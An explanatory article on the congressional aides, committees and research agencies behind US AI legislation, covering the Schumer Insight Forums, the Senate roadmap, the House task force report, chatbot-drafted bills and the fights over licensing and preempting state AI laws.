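# Congressional staff behind US AI legislation, the Insight Forums and the task force reports

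## Who writes AI law in Congress: offices, committees and research agencies

Congressional staff are the aides, lawyers and analysts who work for the members and committees of the United States Congress. Members introduce bills and publish reports under their own names, but staff organise the meetings that lead to them, negotiate the wording and write most of the text. Their work on artificial intelligence has included bills to license AI developers, override state AI laws and control exports of advanced chips, as well as two long policy reports in 2024. Few of these aides work on AI full time, and their names rarely appear on what they write.

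Four groups of staff share the work of writing AI legislation in Congress. Personal staff serve one member and usually cover several subjects each. Committee staff are counsels and policy specialists who serve a committee such as Senate Commerce or House Judiciary. Leadership staff work for party leaders such as the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader. Each chamber also has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn policy instructions into statutory text.

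### From an idea to an introduced bill

An AI bill often starts in a member's personal office. The idea may come from the member, a news story, a company or an advocacy group, and it goes to the aide who covers technology. Roll Call (2024), citing Congressional Research Service figures, reported that the average House member had eight Washington-based aides in 2023 and the average senator had 25 in 2022. Those totals include press and scheduling staff, so the few aides who handle legislation divide all of federal policy among themselves. The aide has to settle which companies the member wants the bill to cover, what those companies must do and which agency will enforce it, and also looks for cosponsors.

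An aide whose member wants a bill to advance talks to committee staff early. After introduction, a bill goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, which can hold hearings and a markup, the session in which members amend a bill and vote on it. Identifying the right committee for an AI bill takes some knowledge. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gives congressional aides a guide to the field, and its May 2026 edition covers 15 committees, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. The two chambers also divide AI issues differently. For example, the Banking Committee in the Senate and the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House oversee the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles chip export controls. A committee counsel can tell a personal office which agency already has the power the office wants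 to create, and whether the chair has any interest in the bill.

The policy then goes to Legislative Counsel. In Burke (2025), *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, the head of the House office described collaborative drafting sessions in which his lawyers also teach aides how to read and explain the text. During the 118th Congress (2023–24), the office prepared 21,484 amendments and 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many bills as members introduced.

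Leadership staff usually get involved after a bill is introduced, when they help decide which bills get floor time and which provisions are attached to a must-pass bill, such as the annual National Defense Authorization Act. In 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer's aides got involved in AI much earlier, organising forums with outside experts before the senators had settled on legislation.

### Why the committees hold the technical knowledge

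Committee counsels deal with the same agencies and many of the same bills from one hearing to the next, which aides in personal offices rarely do. Irwin (2026) writes in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is…* that committee staff prepare briefings for the members of their committee, and personal staff interpret those briefings and adjust them to their own member's priorities. A member who sits on none of the relevant committees has a weaker claim on that help.

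The majority party hires most committee staff because it controls most of the money. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Funding* describes how House committees other than Appropriations seek their budgets through a funding resolution at the start of each Congress. The two parties divide the money, and by House custom the majority takes roughly two-thirds. An election that changes which party controls a chamber therefore also shifts control of most of these jobs, including those held by people who have spent years learning a technical subject.

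Democrats took both chambers from the Republicans in the November 2026 election. The results gave them 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 258 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with four House races undecided on 22 November, according to the Associated Press report *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (ABC News, 2026). From January 2027 Democrats will choose most of the committee staff who work on AI. In May 2026 the senior Democrats on the main committees included Maria Cantwell on Senate Commerce, Zoe Lofgren on House Science and Frank Pallone on House Energy and Commerce. If the current senior Democrats become chairs, their aides stand to move from small minority teams to larger majority ones. Many Republican committee aides will need other work.

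Early recruiting leans towards investigations. The day after the vote, House Judiciary Democrats were looking for counsels and professional staff for legislative work as well as oversight, according to Raw Story's *House Judiciary Committee begins hiring investigators day after Dem midterm blowout* (2026). Macagnone (2026) likewise found in *Now hiring* that the incoming majority needed lawyers for its inquiries into the Trump administration. Congress has thousands of openings, and Newhouse (2026) reported in *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs* that lawmakers hoped to attract people who had left federal agencies. Some of those recruits could bring experience of how agencies buy and use AI. Whether the committees gain AI specialists on balance will depend on what each chair decides to pay for.

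### The shortage of AI expertise

In October 2026 Irwin found that no House member appeared to employ an aide who worked only on AI. The finding covers only people whom representatives employ directly, so it leaves out committee staff, the Senate and specialists on outside fellowships, which have become the usual way to fill the gap. It is consistent with the staffing figures, since an office with eight people in Washington will struggle to assign one of them to a single subject.

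Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting an AI fellow for his personal staff in the 120th Congress, which begins in January 2027. The fellow would join a legislative aide who already handles the topic, and the office wants someone with a background in AI, policy research or national security. Moran has introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require companies building the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. He has also cosponsored the Kill Switch Act, which would require those companies to keep the ability to shut their models down. But he sits on none of the committees that would write major AI legislation. He serves on the China Select Committee, which has technology staff but can't mark up a bill or send one to the floor. A dedicated aide would give him the staff support that a seat on a committee that writes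 AI legislation would have supplied.

The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress nonpartisan analysis of new technologies from 1974, on subjects ranging from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests, until the new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995. The legal scholar George Yin found that committees also lost staff after the 1994 election, most sharply at Ways and Means, the House tax committee, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026).

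In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, called for Congress to rebuild the office. He argues that lawmakers without in-house experts will often hear about a new technology first from the industry that sells it. Six of the largest technology companies together employ more than 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. That ratio is good evidence that the companies have access, but weaker evidence that a revived office would change votes, since members could ignore its reports as easily as anyone else's.

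### What the research agencies supply

Two agencies now do part of the old office's job. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes analysis for members and staff of both parties and doesn't recommend policy. Its catalogue of AI work, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had twelve categories in November 2026. It included work by Todd Kuiken on biosecurity, Kelley M. Sayler on autonomous weapons and Jay B. Sykes on whether antitrust law permits AI companies to cooperate on safety. Laurie Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy, coordinates the list of CRS experts an office can call about AI.

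Harris's work on definitions shows what an aide gets from the Congressional Research Service (CRS). A bill's definition of AI determines whom the bill binds, and it can be so broad that it covers ordinary software or so narrow that it misses next year's systems. Harris (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described AI as computerised systems that behave in ways people commonly think require intelligence, such as learning, solving problems and pursuing goals under uncertainty. The House AI task force cited that paper in its December 2024 report. By April 2025 the emphasis had shifted, and Harris, Wells and Madrid (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Taxonomy*, wrote of machine-based systems whose tasks include generating text, images, audio and video. Harris's later CRS report, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, notes that no single definition is widely accepted and points to the ones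 Congress has already enacted. A drafter can borrow one of these instead of creating a rival definition.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes and assesses technologies, often at the request of committees or individual members. Its AI accountability framework, published in June 2021, groups the questions an auditor should ask about an agency's AI system under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Committee aides preparing a hearing can use the same questions for agency witnesses.

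GAO's newer work is more specific. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, notes that agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, and urges them to collect lessons from past purchases. It lists William Russell and Candice Wright as contacts. In March, GAO reported on how AI can expose or misuse personal data and on the White House budget office's guidance to agencies. The Revolving Door Project took that report as proof that the government is unprepared in *The U.S. Government Isn't Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

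GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in May, sets out a method for comparing the United States with other countries. The analyst picks an outcome, such as influence over global technical standards, then chooses indicators, analyses the data and develops policy options. GAO suggests using the method to rank countries when, for instance, policymakers want to help American companies export AI. The agency typically provides evidence and options like these, and someone in a committee or personal office still has to turn them into a legal duty.

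### Bills drafted with chatbots

In August 2026 Owen Dahlkamp of Politico reported that aides and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to write bill text, and that lawyers in the House Legislative Counsel's office spent longer fixing these drafts than writing their own. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, notes that Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office, and that four congressional staffers said AI use was becoming routine. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he wrote appropriations amendments with Microsoft's Copilot, and that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and questions to ask them.

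The errors are small but can change who benefits from a law. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* gives examples such as wrong citations of earlier statutes and a definition of "state" that covers only the 50 states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a programme. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, pointed to the choice between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant.

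Ballou's example is a policy decision, and someone would still have to make it even with a better model. Shu-Yi Oei and Leigh Osofsky documented an older practice through interviews with government tax counsels, which TaxProf Blog recounts. The House's chief tax drafter questioned staff about their choices and the alternatives before he started writing. A chatbot will produce a finished-looking bill for an aide who has not yet considered those questions. The lawyers then have to work out from the text what the member meant. Politico's sources also worried that aides who draft this way learn less about their own bills. TaxProf Blog suggests that staff could make better use of the tool by going back and forth with it while they work out the policy.

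*Bots in Congress* (Schuman, Harris and Graves, 2023) had advised against relying on language models for this task, because swapping "may" for "shall" changes a law's meaning. By then, Representative Ted Lieu had introduced an AI-drafted measure.

How much of the office's workload comes from chatbots is unclear. Gizmodo's *'It's Absolutely Terrifying'* sets the story beside a 72 percent rise in requests for legislation. That number comes from Burke's April 2025 testimony, where it compares only the first 60 days of two Congresses (3,271 requests in early 2023, 5,623 in early 2025), and Burke did not attribute it to AI. Demand had been climbing for a decade. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 114th Congress (2015–16) and 10,564 in the 118th. The House office has hired to keep up, at a cost in experience, as Burke's figures show:

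| Date | Attorneys | Average experience (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47 | 15.5 |
| 2020 | 53 | 12.8 |
| 2022 | 59 | 12.3 |
| 2024 | 68 | 11.4 |
| April 2025 | 73 | 12.1 |

Stan cites later testimony that the office had 78 attorneys during the first session of the current Congress, 58 percent of them with less than ten years' service. New drafters learn from senior lawyers who are already busy with the backlog, so a large number of poor drafts also slows the training of the people who could fix them.

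### How outsiders can tell who wrote what

A bill lists only its sponsor and cosponsors. CRS names the analysts who write its reports and GAO lists contacts, so staff at the research agencies are the easiest to trace. The evidence about other staff's work is indirect.

Some congressional reports thank staff by name, which is good evidence that a person worked on the document but doesn't show who wrote which chapter or whose objection removed a recommendation. Pay records cover far more people. Both chambers publish their payrolls with names, titles and amounts, so anyone can check whether an aide worked for a senator in the month a bill appeared. But the titles are vague, and a "legislative assistant" may handle AI or water rights. A fellow paid by an outside organisation may not be on the payroll at all. Travel disclosures record which private groups paid for an aide's trip and where it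 went. They show that the group and the aide had contact, but not whether the trip changed the text of a bill.

Trade reporters get closest to the drafting, but they rely on people who often have a stake in the story and can't give their names. Politico granted several of its sources anonymity because they lacked permission to speak. Occasionally a member reveals something directly. In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, posted what looked like evidence that a staffer had drafted legislation with Claude. She then seemed to confirm that Claude had at least edited a bill, but deleted that post and wrote that Claude had only produced a summary.

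Even Legislative Counsel's involvement in a bill has become harder to interpret. By April 2025 the House office had opened a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and want no legal review. A bill formatted this way can look like the office's work when an aide, a lobbyist or a chatbot wrote all of it.

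## The Insight Forums, the Senate roadmap and the House task force report

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, set out his SAFE Innovation framework in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Axios listed its five pillars as security, accountability, democratic foundations, explainability (companies should explain how an algorithm reached its answer) and innovation. These were themes for future bills, which Schumer said committee chairs would still have to propose. To inform the bills, he promised a series of autumn meetings with outside experts, the AI Insight Forums.

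Schumer argued that ordinary hearings were too slow and had the wrong format for AI. At a hearing, senators take turns questioning witnesses in public for a few minutes each, and the witnesses rarely get to argue with one another. Schumer also had a jurisdictional problem. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which he had formed with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, later wrote that AI did not fit neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction. A leader's office could invite people from every part of the field, whereas a committee chair would mostly call witnesses on the part the committee already oversaw.

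### The aides behind the forums

The four senators' own aides organised the forums. The best-documented role is that of Mike Kuiken, Schumer's national security adviser, who had previously spent more than 12 years on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The episode notes for *A Conversation with Mike Kuiken*, an interview on the podcast Memos to the President, mention his work organising the forums. In May 2024, according to Axios, Schumer told the Senate that it would be nowhere in preparing for AI in national security without Kuiken, though senators are usually generous about departing aides. Kuiken left for the private sector the week before the senators published their roadmap.

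There is less evidence about the role of Jon Cardinal, Schumer's economic policy director. In mid-2023 Axios predicted that he and Kuiken would be instrumental in the Senate's efforts to pass an AI law, but this doesn't show which meetings or pages Cardinal handled.

Two aides led the work in Young's office, Axios reported. Lauren O'Brien, the legislative director, had been a policy adviser at Akin Gump, a law and lobbying firm. Dan Cheever, a legislative assistant, had led Young's Commerce Committee work for nearly four years. Duncan Wright, a mathematician on a science fellowship, helped them with research and drafting. Rounds's aide on the effort was Dan Adelstein, who had advised him on national security since 2015. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (2023), delivered at the last forum, the majority leader thanked the staffs of Rounds, Heinrich and Young for organising the series.

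Kuiken and Adelstein were both national security specialists, and Schumer and Young had worked together on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip manufacturing. This background probably helps explain why the senators' later recommendations included a long list of defence projects and money for parts of that law that Congress had not fully funded.

### How a forum ran

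The forums ran from 13 September to 6 December 2023. After a general opening session, they covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as health care and finance, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, the gravest risks from AI, and national security. Most had around 20 guests. The first was larger and included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, along with the presidents of the Writers Guild and the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. The forums were open to all senators and relevant staff but closed to the press and the public.

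The senators acted as moderators. Miller (2023) reconstructed several sessions from interviews with participants in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. The eighth forum, on extreme risks, spent its first hour on risks and its second on solutions. Schumer opened it by giving 17 guests thirty seconds each to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their probabilities of catastrophe and of a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He also said that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. That is one participant's account of a closed meeting, and the individual answers aren't public.

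At the ninth forum, Schumer led a discussion of competition with China, and the other three hosts then moderated their own sections. Schumer put his first questions to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Miller thought this was perhaps the least balanced forum, with two civil society groups and one union among 21 guests.

Besides the hosts, only two senators attended at least part of the eighth session, and only five attended at least part of the ninth. But the eighth drew an unusually large crowd of guests and congressional staff, so some of what the experts said probably reached senators through their aides.

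Afterwards, Schumer's office posted the participants' written statements in releases such as *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. These give each guest's prepared position, but they can't show which argument changed a senator's mind.

The guest lists do allow some checks. Union representatives made up 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums, by Miller's count. Miller also wrote that only two speakers attended more than one forum, but the lists contain at least five repeat names:

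- Schmidt
- Alex Karp of the software company Palantir
- Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association
- Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO's technology institute
- Ylli Bajraktari, who runs Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and later interviewed Kuiken for the podcast

Bargaining over bill text took place outside the forums. Around the time of the seventh forum, the Motion Picture Association was negotiating with aides to the sponsors of the NO FAKES Act, a draft bill against unauthorised digital replicas of people. The studios wanted stronger free-speech protections before they would support it. Lobbyists can ask for changes to specific sentences in such talks, but there was little chance to do that in a forum with 20 guests and a two-hour limit.

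### From nine forums to 31 pages

At the final session, Schumer said the work would continue with drafting bipartisan legislation, Fortune (2023) reported. Rounds told the press it was time for the committees to step in. The four senators published their roadmap five months later, on 15 May 2024. Its policy text ends on page 20 of 31, and most of the remaining pages list the forum attendees.

The most concrete recommendation is to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation. The senators took the figure from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired. They asked the Appropriations Committee to reach that level as soon as possible and to draft emergency funding to close the gap in the meantime. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) notes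 that the House task force later put 2023 federal investment in AI research and development at $2.9 billion. The increase would be roughly tenfold, though the two figures may not cover the same activities.

The senators also endorsed some existing bills, including the CREATE AI Act, which would permanently authorize the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and other tools for researchers. Another bill they endorsed would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure how automation affects jobs. They also supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and said it should address data brokers.

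The senators were much less definite about regulating advanced AI models. Forum participants had disagreed about how to decide which systems to regulate. Some proposed technical thresholds, such as the amount of computation or the number of parameters in a model, and others wanted to classify systems by use. The senators preferred rules based on a system's capabilities, and asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release. They also asked committees to define AGI and assess how likely it was, to develop a framework for export controls on powerful AI systems, and to consider whether developers needed new liability standards.

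In the May 2024 roadmap, four senators favoured a capability-based approach but did not specify which capabilities should trigger a legal duty or which agency should enforce it.

### The shadow report and the senators' defence

Within days, AI Now, Accountable Tech, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other critics released a "shadow" report, which they shared first with Axios (2024). They argued that the senators had promised public money for innovation without saying how it would protect people, and that the process had begun with industry in charge. They wanted enforceable laws on labour, surveillance, racial justice, immigration, poverty and climate change.

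The complaint about money is well founded, since the roadmap's most specific commitment is a spending target. The complaint about industry's influence is harder to judge. Unions and civil rights groups attended from the first forum onwards, and the senators said that existing civil rights and consumer protection laws must apply to AI. But attending a forum is weak evidence of influence over a document that aides wrote months later. Parts of the industry were unhappy too. Collin McCune, who ran government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was disappointed that the senators had paid so little attention to whether open-source AI would still be allowed.

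The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote that it meant the roadmap to complement the committees' work, and that its list of proposals was not exhaustive. Earlier in May, Schumer had said the Senate would not wait for a single comprehensive plan, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). Committees would turn the recommendations into bills, and he expected Senator Amy Klobuchar's proposals on AI in elections to be ready first.

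This is a fair description of how the Senate usually legislates. It also meant that progress depended on committees acting in the last seven months of a Congress, during an election campaign. Republicans won the Senate that November, and Schumer lost control of the floor schedule.

### The House task force

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the House task force in February 2024. The Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) announced that the task force would seek to write a comprehensive report, with policy proposals developed in consultation with the committees of jurisdiction. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired the task force, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. *Obernolte Bera Discuss Future of AI* (Ripon Society, 2025) describes Obernolte as the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence.

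The task force had 12 members from each party, drawn from 20 House committees. It met 25 times in 2024 and consulted more than 100 experts. House leaders dealt with the jurisdiction problem by putting members of most of the relevant committees on one panel, whereas Schumer had held meetings outside the committee system.

The task force's work ended on 17 December 2024, when Johnson and Jeffries received its report. The report has 273 pages, 66 findings and 15 chapters on subjects from government use of AI to agriculture. The number of recommendations is less certain. Kudrin and colleagues give 85, Obernolte gave 89 in *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte* in January 2026, and both numbers appear in the report. Obernolte has said the task force wrote it as a checklist for future Congresses.

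### Who wrote the House report

The acknowledgments list Dean Alderucci, Holten Stringer, Alan McQuinn and Connie Hsueh as lead staff. At least three of the four have worked at the House Science Committee, as employees or fellows.

McQuinn had the most experience writing AI law. He had covered AI for the committee's Democrats since 2019 and had helped draft and negotiate the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the CHIPS and Science Act. Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025) shows that he was still on the committee's professional staff in August 2025. Hsueh, a physicist, joined the committee on a fellowship after a Stanford doctorate in which she designed semiconductor quantum circuits, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Connie Hsueh, 2023-2024 AIP Congressional Science Fellow* (2023).

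Alderucci is director of research at Carnegie Mellon's Center for AI and Patent Analysis, where he works on extracting knowledge from legal documents, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Dean Alderucci*. An invitation list attached to a travel approval from the House Committee on Ethics (2025) lists him in April 2025 as a "Congressional Innovation Fellow" at the Science Committee.

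Members' personal staff also contributed. Will Burns, Obernolte's senior legislative assistant, helped draft, negotiate and publish the report, according to *Will Burns*, a profile on the website of STM, a publishers' association. The task force had equal numbers from each party, so aides had to find wording that both sides would accept.

The lead authors' experience probably explains some of the difference in detail between the two documents. Unlike the Senate roadmap, the House report has appendices on how AI works and on the difficulty of defining it, both of which would be useful to an aide starting a bill.

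### What the task force postponed

According to the chapter on preemption, Congress could override state AI laws by setting uniform national rules, fixing a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not, or temporarily barring states from acting. The task force asked Congress to commission a study of the federal and state rules that already apply to AI in different sectors, but it did not recommend any of these forms of preemption. Within months, Republicans were trying to enact a moratorium on state AI laws.

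The task force also left export controls for later, although the senators had already asked committees to consider controls on powerful AI systems and security mechanisms built into chips. It held back on copyright because so many lawsuits were pending. It did not conclude that the government should restrict models whose weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour) are publicly available, but left room for future restrictions.

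| | Senate process | House process |
|---|---|---|
| Convened by | Schumer, with Rounds, Heinrich and Young | Speaker Johnson and Democratic leader Jeffries |
| Members | 4 senators | 24 representatives from 20 committees |
| Openness | Closed forums, with published guest lists and written statements | Hearings and roundtables, listed in an appendix |
| Staffing | Leadership and personal staff | Four lead staff, at least three with Science Committee ties, plus personal staff |
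| Output | 31 pages, May 2024 | 273 pages, December 2024 |
| State AI laws | No recommendation on preemption | A study |

### Which recommendations became law

The clearest match between the two reports and a new law is on intimate deepfakes. The senators had supported considering legislation against them, and the House task force had listed such images among the harms of synthetic content. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Klobuchar and the Republican senator Ted Cruz had introduced the bill in June 2024. Neither had helped write the roadmap, and the issue had enough support of its own that the bill might well have passed without either report.

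The National AI Research Resource has moved more slowly, even though both reports backed it. Bills to codify it cleared committees in both chambers in 2023–24 but did not become law, FedScoop reported. Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had served on the task force, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025. Beyer said that June, in Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025), that members had refiled all their earlier proposals but no committee had taken them up. The House had been occupied with government funding and Trump's tax and spending bill.

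A year later, in June 2026, the House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act 29–0. At the same meeting, members amended a bill on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, so that the centre would assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Several of the report's lead staff had worked at this committee, and Obernolte chairs its research subcommittee, so people there knew the report's recommendations well. But the earlier version of the CREATE AI Act had also cleared committee and went no further.

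In April 2026 Obernolte and Lieu combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals into one bill. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a way to carry out the task force's main recommendations. The need for such a package 16 months after the report suggests that Congress had enacted little of what the report recommended. Some recommendations could advance without a new law. Obernolte has pointed out that many match the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including wider access to computing power for researchers and AI education in schools.

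In December 2025, House Democrats created their own commission on AI and the innovation economy, with Lieu among its co-chairs, and said that Democrats from the old task force would have key roles, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone are ex officio co-chairs. If they take over the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees in January 2027, their counsels can draw on both the commission's work and the task force's checklist, which, unlike the commission's work, has Republican signatures.

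## Committee staff and the bills on licensing, state AI laws and chip exports

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law began holding public hearings on AI in May 2023, four months before Schumer's first Insight Forum. Schumer considered ordinary hearings too slow. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. They published an outline for an AI law five days before the first forum met.

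### Licensing

Blumenthal opened the first hearing, on 16 May, with a recording of a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Sam Altman of OpenAI then told the senators that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw a licence. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this as a time when OpenAI openly advocated licensing. In July the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who focused on more severe risks.

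Counsels do much of the work for a series like this. They approach possible witnesses, read the written testimony and draft questions for their senator, usually separately from the other party's staff. A chair and a senior minority member who want a joint proposal need their aides to agree on much more than a witness list.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 8 September had five parts:

- An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It could audit them.
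- People harmed by AI could sue. Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, would not protect AI companies.
- Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries.
- Developers would disclose information about their training data and their models' limits, and users would know when they were dealing with an AI system.
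- Consumers would have control over their personal data, with extra protection for children.

Brad Smith of Microsoft and William Dally of Nvidia testified four days later, so the subcommittee could question two large companies about a specific proposal. But the framework was an outline that didn't specify the technical threshold for needing a licence or whether the oversight body would sit inside an existing department. A drafter has to settle both points to finish a licensing bill.

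Two years later, in September 2025, the two senators introduced their main bill on advanced models, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme at the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026. By then the larger dispute in Congress was whether federal law should override state AI laws.

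### The moratorium as a budget provision

Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025, seven short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on an ordinary bill. Budget reconciliation avoids that threshold. Congress first passes a budget resolution that tells committees how much to change spending or revenue. Those committees each write part of the bill, and the Senate can pass the combined bill by a simple majority after limited debate.

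The Byrd rule restricts what such a bill may contain. A senator can object to a provision that doesn't change spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy purpose. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break it, after hearing arguments from both parties' committee staff. The counsels who write a provision therefore have to defend it as a budget measure, even if its sponsors describe it differently in public.

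The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its part of the 2025 bill on 14 May, including a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The drafters placed the moratorium inside an appropriation for the Commerce Department to replace old information systems with AI. Punchbowl News' *Spectrum and AI get the Senate treatment* reports that they planned to tell the parliamentarian that the department couldn't spend the money as directed if a patchwork of state AI laws got in its way. The link was weak, because a state law on how private employers use AI in hiring, for instance, would have little effect on the department's computers. Ted Cruz, the chair of Senate Commerce, and Mike Rounds both supported the moratorium but weren't sure it complied with the Byrd rule.

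The House passed the bill by one vote. In June, Senate Commerce rewrote the provision so that a state would have to stop enforcing its AI regulations to get money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program, which pays for high-speed internet connections. The change tied the moratorium more directly to federal spending, but also weakened it, since a large state could keep its laws by refusing the money.

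The moratorium was apparently designed to apply only to states that took the funds, but an aide to Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Axios (2025) that his office had found nothing in the text that limited it to those states. On that reading, states that refused the money would have lost their AI laws anyway, and the Byrd rule problem would have returned. Hawley was planning an amendment with Democrats to remove the provision.

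Cruz later limited the condition to a new broadband fund. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with him and then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, and Cruz voted with the majority.

The Byrd rule shaped the moratorium's wording, but it failed because senators opposed it. Reconciliation made their opposition easier to discover because senators can offer amendments one after another at the end of the debate. Republican leaders therefore couldn't keep the moratorium inside a popular bill without a separate vote on it.

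### The second attempt and the people negotiating

Late in 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to that bill, so aides could write preemption as a plain legal rule with no spending attached. But the bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. A large bipartisan coalition opposed Scalise's plan, and he eventually admitted defeat (Areas Munhoz and Brody, 2025, *The tech battles won't slow down in 2026*). That December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge those laws, but it can't repeal them.

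Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, led her party's negotiations during both attempts. AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) names the aides to watch on each side in March 2026, after the White House had sent Congress its own framework for preemption:

| Aide | Position in March 2026 | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Lila Helms | Cantwell's staff director | Highest-ranking Democratic aide on Senate Commerce |
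| Ali Nouri | Cantwell's senior policy director | Expected to lead her AI negotiations |
| Cyrus Artz | Senior policy adviser to Speaker Johnson | A policy lead for House Republicans |
| Bijan Koohmaraie | Scalise's policy director | A policy lead for House Republicans |
| Ryan Baasch | Deputy director, National Economic Council | Lead staff negotiator for the administration |

Nouri had worked on legislative affairs and science policy in the Biden administration. Both House Republican leads worked for party leaders, although the Energy and Commerce Committee had jurisdiction. The committee's spokesman, Matt VanHyfte, told Axios (2026) that it was the "tip of the spear" on AI regulation in the House. But the staffing suggests that its counsels had to share control of the most contested question. That is understandable, since a committee could not have fixed the causes of the two previous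 defeats on its own.

Rob Hicks, legislative director for task force chair Jay Obernolte, told a conference in February 2024 that Obernolte would preempt state activity on AI, Axios (2024) reported. Ten months later, the House task force recommended only a study of the question. At the February conference, John Beezer, a senior adviser to Cantwell, described three equally likely outcomes for AI and privacy legislation. One was that Congress would do nothing because "that's what we always do."

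### The case for and against preemption

Supporters of preemption want developers to follow one set of rules. More than 100 AI bills became law across 38 states in 2025, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). That total includes laws on deepfakes, data privacy and automated hiring, and many of the laws don't regulate how companies build models. The case for a single set of rules is strongest for the development of the most advanced models, because a company usually trains one model for the whole country. It is much weaker for hiring or consumer protection, where businesses already deal with different state laws.

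Opponents object mainly that states would lose their laws before Congress had replaced them. Neither 2025 attempt produced a federal safety law to do so. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Dario Amodei, who wants federal disclosure rules for powerful models, criticised a ten-year preemption as "too blunt." States have also acted faster than Congress, so a moratorium would stop the governments most likely to respond to a new harm.

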